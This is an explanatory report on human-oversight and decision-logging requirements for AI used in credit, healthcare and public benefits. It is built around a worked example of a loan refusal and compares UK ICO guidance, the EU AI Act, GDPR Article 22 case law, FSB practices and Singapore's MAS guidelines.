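# Human oversight and decision logging for AI in financial services, healthcare and the public sector

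## What are human oversight and decision logging?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets people understand, check, correct or stop it. Decision logging means recording each decision the system contributed to: the inputs, the system's version and output, what a person did with that output, the reasons and the time. Banks, hospitals and public bodies use AI to prepare decisions about credit, treatment and benefits. Regulators in all three fields increasingly specify when a person must review such a decision and what records must be kept as proof of the review. Without those records, an auditor or judge would have difficulty telling whether the review took place.

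Suppose a woman applies to a British bank for an £8,000 loan. The bank's model scores her application below the cut-off and drafts a refusal. An employee opens the case and presses "confirm", and the letter goes out in the employee's name. The employee may not have decided anything. UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated when it involved no meaningful human involvement. Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with significant effects (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). So if the employee's involvement wasn't meaningful, the bank must give the applicant information about the decision and allow her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

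The ICO gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The employee should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The employee should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks do not meet them because they leave some decisions unchecked. The ICO also says that organisations should record how the human was involved.

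The click shows only that somebody with the employee's login pressed a button at 14:02. It doesn't show that the employee read the woman's bank statements, knew what the score leaves out, or had permission to approve a loan that the model had scored below the approval threshold. The bank needs a note of what the employee looked at and why they agreed to show the review, a training record to show the knowledge, and a written delegation of authority to show the permission.

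### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Many oversight terms describe where the person stands in relation to the system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group drew up, name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these terms, along with "human-out-of-the-loop", and examines the ethical assumptions that came with them.

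Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The loan case, as described, fits this definition because no letter leaves the bank until the employee confirms it.

In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. The bank would send refusals automatically, while an analyst would follow the refusal rate on a dashboard and could suspend the model if refusals doubled overnight. The analyst might well catch a broken data feed within the hour, but would almost certainly miss one applicant's mistyped income.

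With a human in command, people set the system's limits and degree of autonomy but do not approve individual decisions. For example, a credit committee that never reviews individual applications might allow the model to refuse those for less than £10,000, require larger ones to go to an underwriter, and keep the power to withdraw the model.

A bank can have all three arrangements at once, but on the ICO's reading only the employee in the loop could make this particular refusal a human decision. Designing a system happens too early to count, and monitoring it leaves individual cases unexamined. The ICO does treat a decision as human when people fix a simple rule in advance and software merely applies it, as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept. The Canadian government makes a similar distinction for its own departments. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated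 Decision-Making* excludes a system that only enforces a minimum age of 18 clearly set in regulation. A model that weighs someone's repayment history differs because it evaluates a person, and nobody decided the result in advance.

The vocabulary's bigger weakness is that it describes the reviewer's position but not what the reviewer does there. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An employee who sees a low score first may, in good faith, read an ambiguous bank statement as confirming it.

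Rubber-stamping is a cruder failure, in which the reviewer approves outputs without examining them. An employee with two hundred cases to clear by five o'clock may do this knowingly. The bank's records would then contain a long run of agreements, but they would also contain one if a careful reviewer were checking a good model.

In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) reported "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". In medicine, the American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the "human in the loop" concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to shape the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides its output. The governance loop covers who approves the tool and on what evidence, and the learning loop covers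 who monitors it after deployment and answers for changes to the model. The loan employee has the equivalent of the clinical loop's role, and the bank could have a diligent person in that role but nobody responsible for the other three loops.

### Three kinds of record

Guidance often uses words like "logging" and "documentation" for three kinds of document without distinguishing between them. Different people produce these documents at different times, and each kind is evidence of something different.

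| Record | What it covers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical event log | What the system did | Model version, input data, score, cut-off, time of each step, errors |
| Decision log | What the bank decided about a person, who decided it and why | The refusal, the employee's identity, the material the employee consulted, agreement or override, reasons |
| Governance documents | How the organisation controls the system | Entry in the model inventory, validation report, committee approval, the employee's delegated authority |

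Software writes the event log automatically, so organisations usually have plenty of event data. A bank with a complete event log may still be unable to explain why it refused an applicant, because the log does not include the employee's reasons, which never passed through the model. If the decision log omits the model version, nobody can later reproduce the score that the employee saw. Governance documents show that the bank had a review procedure, but not whether anyone followed it in a particular case.

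The ICO's sentence about recording how the human was involved therefore calls for a decision log, which neither of the other records can replace. The log needs to cover agreements as well as overrides, the cases in which a reviewer departed from the system's output, because the ICO expects meaningful involvement in every decision. Reviewers have the least reason to write up the agreements.

An audit trail links the three kinds of record in a tamper-evident way, so that an outsider can reconstruct the sequence of events, including the application, the model version, the score, the employee involved and the reason for the decision. The link can be as simple as a case number shared by every system. The trail is only useful if the records still exist when someone asks for them, so logging rules usually set a retention period, the time for which an organisation must keep a record.

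### What oversight is for

Regulators want people involved for several reasons, and these start to pull apart once one asks who the person should be.

If human review is meant to catch errors, the reviewer needs knowledge of lending, enough time, and evidence that the model did not use, such as a letter in which the applicant explains a gap in her earnings. The bank needs a record of both the reviewer's own assessment and the model's so that it can compare them with what happened later. This is harder for refused applications, because the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. It has to re-examine a sample of these applications, which requires the original inputs.

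Accountability requires someone more senior, who has the power to change or withdraw the system but may never review an individual application. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when the technology acts autonomously. The bank can't pass the blame to its software, so it has to decide which manager answers for the model. The relevant records are the governance documents, which show who approved the model's use for refusals, on what evidence and within what limits. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important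 than having a person approve each case.

Putting a junior employee's name on the letter and treating that employee as the safeguard is a bad way to pursue accountability. AMIA likewise objects that hospitals expect clinicians, who train for years in medicine and not in computing, to understand an algorithm and override it at the bedside. It considers "clinician checks output" insufficient because a clinician has so little information in one encounter.

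The affected woman, by contrast, wants to be heard by someone who can reverse the refusal. The employee who confirmed it is a poor choice because they would be defending their own decision. The record of this review has to contain the reasons for the refusal in words she can dispute, not just a score of 512, along with her reply and what the reviewer did about it. The review also comes too late to make the original refusal a human decision. The ICO describes a retail bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that such decisions lack meaningful human involvement.

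### Which requirements bind

Requirements for review and records carry very different legal weight. Statutes, which are passed by a legislature, carry the most, and a breach can lead to fines or a court case. Regulations in the ordinary sense rank below statutes and are the detailed rules that a ministry or agency makes under powers given by a statute. The EU calls the EU AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "regulations" too, but they belong with the statutes because the EU's legislature passed them and they apply directly.

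The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR's articles on automated decisions and on information owed to individuals, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human review, Rijo (2026) reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has appealed.

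A binding administrative directive is an instruction from the centre of a government to its own departments. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers about 97 federal institutions but places no duty on private banks. A department that cannot meet a requirement has to seek an exception from a central review board. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and it expressly includes systems that review benefit applications and recommend approval or denial. Under UK data protection law, by contrast, a genuine human review takes a decision outside the provisions on automated decision-making.

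Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects, and it usually does not bind by itself. Sometimes it consists of worked examples, as in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good and poor practice from the supervisory work and industry contacts of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Guidance can also inform a statutory code. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft from March 2026, the ICO says its guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published that November, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decision-making as "forthcoming".

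Accreditation standards come from the bodies, often private, that certify hospitals, laboratories and similar organisations. Accreditation may be voluntary, but a hospital has little choice if an insurer will pay only accredited hospitals.

Voluntary frameworks have the least legal force. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) opens with a notice that the board's decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final version still calls on firms to set risk-based triggers for when AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of actions using software tools) must seek human approval.

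Some guidance matters to banks even though it is not regulation. For example, the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors.

Examinations are the most direct way for voluntary guidance to gain force. Supervisors who inspect a bank can compare its loan files with published good practice and treat a gap as evidence that the bank has neglected a broader binding duty, such as managing its risks. Licensing authorities ask applicants to describe their controls and can make those controls a condition of the licence. In procurement, a hospital or ministry can copy a voluntary framework into its contract with a supplier, which makes the framework binding on that supplier. Litigation is the least predictable route. A court need not follow guidance, but a claimant's lawyer can offer it as evidence of what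 a careful organisation would have done. If the woman sued over her refusal and the bank's only record was the click at 14:02, her lawyer could use the ICO's sentence about keeping a record in this way.

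## What do general AI and data protection laws require?

Two EU laws would govern the loan refusal if the bank were in Dublin instead of London. The EU AI Act regulates the scoring model. It requires anyone who supplies or uses a model for a listed high-risk purpose to make human oversight possible and keep logs, however many people check the output. The GDPR regulates the refusal, but its restriction on automated decisions applies only if nobody was meaningfully involved. The UK's general law on the subject is a data protection rule that Parliament rewrote in 2025.

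### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act applies its most extensive requirements to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III or if it falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I.

| Use | Annex | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect financial fraud | III | 2 December 2027 |
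| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | III | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluating, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or triaging emergency patients | III | 2 December 2027 |
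| Medical devices and diagnostic tests that an outside body must assess before sale | I | 2 August 2028 |

The last row covers a lot of clinical software. EU medical device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and an outside body must assess devices in those classes. A hospital's rota planner is not a medical device, so the row does not cover it.

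The credit entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act excludes a bank's fraud detection model, but data protection law can still apply to what the model does. The ICO, for instance, treats freezing someone's account over suspected fraud as a potentially significant decision.

Article 6 contains the one general exemption for Annex III systems. It covers a system that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, flags departures from past decisions for a person to review, or does preparatory work. Software that copies figures from payslips into an application form might qualify, but a credit-scoring system won't, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

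A bank also can't take its system out of the high-risk class by having an employee review the credit score before the decision letter goes out. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status. The Act's wording supports that reading. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate creditworthiness, whoever makes the final decision, and Article 14 expressly covers systems that recommend decisions for people to take. If human review exempted a system, the duty to make oversight possible would apply only to systems that nobody was overseeing.

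The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects the authorities that enforce the Act to start from the Commission's reading. A bank that classifies its model differently would then need to document why.

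### Logging and oversight, article by article

The EU AI Act divides obligations between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 requires providers to design high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

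Article 12 therefore requires a technical event log, not a decision log, as defined in the previous section. A credit model can comply without recording which employee confirmed a refusal.

Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

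- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies, such as a run of strange scores for applicants with short credit histories;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions that people then take;
- interpret the output correctly, which for a score of 512 means knowing at least the cut-off and what pulled the score down;
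- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The override requirement affects software design. If the bank's case-handling screen offers "confirm" and "refer to supervisor" but no way to approve an applicant below the cut-off, the employee can't reverse a rejection. The automation bias requirement is weaker. The provider only has to help the overseer remain aware of the tendency, and a warning in the manual might be enough.

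An analyst who watches a dashboard and can suspend the model could satisfy Article 14, which does not require a person to approve each loan, benefit or diagnosis. For remote biometric identification, however, the Act requires two competent people to verify each match separately before the deployer acts on it, with an exception available in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The limit to logs "under their control" matters when a vendor hosts a bank's model, because the bank may then hold no logs. Both companies could comply and the bank could still be unable to reconstruct a refusal, unless its contract gives it access to the vendor's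 logs.

Six months is also short compared with how long disputes take. The Uber fine, for example, came in August 2026, about four years after the last of the deactivations. A company that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum would have had none left for most of those decisions. Sector rules often require much longer retention, but data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

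Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out most of the duties of a bank, hospital or ministry that buys an AI system from someone else. As the deployer, it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

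Financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty, and they keep their AI logs as part of the documents that law already requires. They don't need a separate filing system for the logs, but they must still assign competent overseers.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to the dates in the table. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 or the list of purposes in Annex III.

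Older systems may be exempt for much longer. These duties apply to a system already on the market or in service before its deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model if their design stays the same. A lender that puts a scoring model into service in November 2027 could run it for years without keeping the logs the Act requires. Lenders rebuild their scoring models fairly often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether an ordinary rebuild counts as a significant change.

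Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This deadline covers ageing benefits systems, but private lenders have no equivalent deadline for their ageing credit models.

It is also unclear which of the Act's duties will apply in full to medical device manufacturers. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that limit some duties for certain Annex I products where the product law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the duties on logging, oversight design and the provider's retention of logs. These rules cannot limit Article 26, so even if manufacturers end up with lighter duties, hospitals will still have to assign competent overseers and keep the logs they control.

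Some software, such as a triage tool that is also a medical device, will fall under both annexes. The amendments require its provider to follow the assessment procedure in the medical device law, but they set no separate start date for such systems. Planning for the Annex III deadline is safer because it comes first.

The omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which is easy to confuse with Article 26. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI literate. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses to record the measures they take under Article 4. Those records could help to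 show an overseer's training, although attendance at a general AI course would be weak evidence that someone understands a particular credit model.

### Guidelines and standards still to come

The Act requires the people overseeing a bank's AI system to have competence and authority, but it doesn't specify how much. The European Commission must issue guidelines on these duties. It was originally assigned to cover the requirements for the system itself, including Articles 12 and 14, and the European Parliament and Council added the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission's May draft on classification still described the guidelines on high-risk requirements and obligations as future work. Separate guidelines on how to combine the Act with product laws, such as the one for medical devices, are due by 1 August 2027.

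Technical standards would give more detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Providers do not have to use the standard, but one that chooses another method has to prove that it works.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). An international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only AI system logging. Such standards could settle details that Article 12 leaves open, such as which events to record and in what format. According to White & Case, many of the standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were still in development when the omnibus took effect. Orrick explains that the amended Act also requires the Commission to request standards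 that cover both the AI Act and the product laws, so that a device manufacturer can follow one set instead of two.

Until usable standards exist, providers have to choose their own log fields and justify them. A cautious bank would ask its supplier for a log that records both the reviewer's action and the model's output, because a supplier that does only the minimum under Article 12 won't provide one by default.

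### When the GDPR restricts an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable. It covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO's example of an online credit refusal comes from the GDPR's preamble. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect.

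An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Automated decisions can use health data and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. This restriction matters more to hospitals and health insurers than to most lenders.

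Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would let a bank avoid the rule by having someone click to approve each decision. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2017 guidelines, which their present joint board later endorsed. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, by criteria much like the ICO's. Article 22 itself doesn't contain the word "meaningful", so the EU test comes from this guidance.

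National authorities have since added detail. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced guidance on meaningful human intervention in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), with loan applications and online job applications among its examples. According to Rijo, the consultation draft of the guidance required assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The second requirement is harder to demonstrate through written policies, because only individual cases can show that anyone used the authority.

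The Uber decision is the largest application of the rule so far. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, the case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that software had suspended some accounts over suspected fraud and had suspended or permanently closed others over low customer ratings. The effect was significant because blocked drivers could not earn anything on the platform. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). But the Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, so the case offers little guidance on the harder question of how much involvement is enough.

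### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders often buy their scores from credit bureaus. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected the bureaus' long-standing argument that they fell outside Article 22 because they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The German court that heard the dispute found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer a loan in almost all cases.

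The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly and was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the bureau would owe the applicant no information about the logic of the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it. Data protection authorities had already taken that view.

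A bureau's legal position therefore depends on what its customers do. Suppose a bank's employees read bank statements, listen to explanations and regularly approve people with poor scores. There is then a good argument that the bank doesn't draw strongly on the score, and that the bureau isn't making the decision. But if another bank buys the same score and refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, the bureau has made an automated decision about each of them. The bureau's own logs don't show how each bank uses the score, so it would need the banks' records of how often, and why, employees departed from it.

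If a bank employee nearly always follows a score bought from a credit bureau, the bureau is still covered by Article 22, even though a person formally issued the refusal. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender can't know exactly how many overrides would be enough. Setting a quota for overrides would be a mistake, since employees could meet it by approving applicants at random.

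### What the person can have explained

A refused applicant needs to know the reasons for the refusal in order to contest it. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's credit as insufficient.

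The Court required the controller (the organisation responsible for the data processing) to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used in the assessment, and how. Handing over a complex formula or the algorithm isn't enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. The woman refused £8,000, for example, might learn that the model would have approved her if it had counted six more months of earnings.

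A controller can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse outright to answer. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the controller's interest against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The word "actually" gives companies a stronger practical reason than the text of Article 12 does to keep the model version and inputs from the day of the decision.

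Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to an explanation that depends on it do not apply when a person really made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. Someone significantly affected by a deployer's decision that relied on an Annex III system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I.

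The GDPR rule may change. The Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, together with the AI omnibus, and the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the amendments as of summer 2026, according to White & Case. Rijo reports that the Commission has tried to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition. The UK has already made a similar change.

### The UK's different bargain

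The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Article 22A makes meaningful human involvement an explicit statutory test, whereas EU authorities had to infer it from the word "solely". The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that its guidance under the old article already ruled out token gestures and rubber stamps, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

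The Act also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The ICO's reason is that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge its result. A manager can check a late-arrival warning against clock-in times, but a loan employee usually can't tell whether a score built from two hundred variables is right. Ministers can also make regulations specifying when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act.

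Parliament's larger change lets a UK bank refuse loans automatically without fitting one of the three EU exceptions. The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026). The tighter conditions still apply to health data and other special categories, and the bank can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public interest purposes.

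This changes the bank's incentives. In the EU, a bank may be tempted to insert a nominal reviewer to avoid a prohibition. In the UK, it can admit that the model decides, provided it gives the applicant the four safeguards set out earlier. If it pretends that an employee decided, and therefore offers no safeguards, it breaks the law for no obvious gain. The disadvantage of the UK approach falls on applicants who never complain, because no person has to look at their cases and even a badly wrong refusal stands.

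So how well the UK regime works depends heavily on what happens after someone challenges a decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the March draft, separates human involvement, which comes before the decision takes effect, from human intervention, which the person requests afterwards. The organisation should give the reviewer all the relevant data the system used, and the reviewer should consider any new evidence from the applicant. The organisation must act on the request within a month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. Spot checks don't meet the duty to provide human intervention either, since the applicant has no control over which cases the bank checks.

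In the draft, the ICO also treats regular changes to challenged decisions by reviewers as a possible sign of a fault in the system. This sign is imperfect because people who challenge a refusal may be more likely than others to have good grounds. A low rate of changes could mean either that the model is accurate or that the reviewers defer to it.

The draft requires the explanation to give information about the particular decision rather than repeat the privacy notice. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. This resembles the Court of Justice's position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, although that ruling and *SCHUFA* both came after Brexit and don't bind UK courts.

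The consultation on the draft has closed, and the ICO's *Technology* listed the final version among its planned guidance for winter 2026. In the draft, the ICO uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for what it expects organisations to do to comply. Organisations "must" inform people and respond in time, but they "should" record how a person was involved and use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. A bank that treats these records as optional takes a considerable risk, because the UK GDPR separately requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance, and it will have to prove any claim that its employee made the decision.

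## When must a person be involved in a financial decision?

Data protection law focuses on the person a decision affects, while financial regulators mostly focus on how much damage a system could do. Under their guidance, a bank should match its oversight to that risk, but a person seldom has to approve every decision. Little in this guidance would entitle the woman who was refused £8,000 to a human decision. A few binding rules do require a person to do a specific task, such as restarting a trading system that has shut itself down.

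### The Financial Stability Board's six forms of oversight

Sound Practice 10, one of twelve in the FSB's voluntary report of October 2026, covers human oversight. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) summarises it as effective supervision in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each application. The June consultation draft also included explainability and materiality (roughly, how much an error would matter to the institution and its customers).

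In that draft, the FSB said that effective oversight tangibly improves decisions, prevents harm or provides redress. It said the people responsible must have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Ability and authority resemble the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, but incentive goes beyond them. A loan employee might understand the model and have permission to overrule it, but still confirm every refusal because the bank counts cases closed per hour and each override requires a memo. The FSB's remedy is to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. It also wanted firms to track overrides, look for patterns in them and assess whether the overseers are effective.

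The draft lists six common forms of oversight. Three of them use the terms introduced at the start of this report, though the FSB's definitions differ slightly.

| Form | What it means in the June draft | The FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people to monitor performance, while people keep control | Staff respond to automated alerts |
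| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or only when necessary | A chatbot answers routine queries, and staff step in if it detects frustration or has too many requests |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy to allow, set guardrails and manage the overall impact | Highly autonomous systems, such as AI agents |
| Kill switch | People can halt or constrain the system, all at once or in stages | Disabling algorithmic trading |
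| Contestability | People affected can appeal and obtain redress | A customer appeals a loan denial, suspecting unacceptable bias |

The first form is the only one in which a person reviews every decision before it takes effect. The FSB considered it potentially suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, and gave health insurance as the example. Coverage denials in that field have led to separate rules. The FSB used a refused loan to illustrate contestability. Under these examples, the woman could expect an appeal but not necessarily a human decision beforehand, which is close to her position under the UK's new data protection rules.

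Firms can combine forms of oversight and move between them. If tests of a credit model produced worrying results, for instance, a bank could have employees check more of the model's decisions, or limit it to small loans until the problem was fixed. The FSB expected AI-in-the-loop monitoring to become more necessary as firms run more systems than their staff can watch.

One respondent to the consultation, Shankar S, objected that the list leaves out independence from the system being overseen. In several of the FSB's examples, the AI's own output determines when a person gets involved, as when it gives a low confidence score or detects a customer's frustration. This is a serious weakness for catching errors, because if the loan model misreads the woman's income but gives the result a high confidence score, the employee gets no alert. The draft does tell firms to give monitoring to staff who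 did not design the system, but those staff can still depend on the system's alerts. A bank could reduce the problem by also sending them a random sample of high-confidence decisions.

The final report put more weight on AI agents. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses of agents and dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat them as "synthetic employees". DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The FSB still expects less from small institutions, and for low-risk uses, than from large banks that use AI in critical functions.

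### Singapore's two deadlines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS expects institutions to assign clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and cover AI supplied by third parties. Institutions can scale these measures to the risk.

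According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and the institution's capabilities take effect on 7 October 2028.

According to Fintech News Singapore, the November 2025 draft classed human oversight of AI systems as a life cycle control, along with testing, monitoring and explainability. It put keeping an inventory of AI systems and assessing their risks under risk management systems. If the final text keeps that arrangement, a Singapore bank must know by October 2027 which of its models refuse loans and who is accountable for them, but has another year to set up controls for employees to check the refusals.

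This order makes some sense, since a bank can't match its controls to a model's risk before it has assessed that risk. The draft listed three factors for institutions to consider in that assessment: impact, complexity and reliance. A model that refuses loans has a large impact on applicants, while a tool that summarises internal meetings usually does not. Reliance is harder to judge. If it means how far the bank depends on the model's output, adding a reviewer could lower the model's rating, and the bank would have to show that the reviewer has a real effect. The AI Act avoids this problem, at least on the European Commission's reading, because adding a reviewer doesn't change a system's class.

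Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) says the MAS draft ranges from baseline governance policies to comprehensive life cycle controls. To choose a point on that range, institutions can use a handbook with case studies that MAS published in March 2026 and developed with a consortium of 24 members, including banks and insurers. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will also consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

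Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS can consider how well an institution has followed them when it assesses the institution's risk.

### Reviewing a model and reviewing a decision

American guidance focuses on the model. On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses or bad decisions when a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

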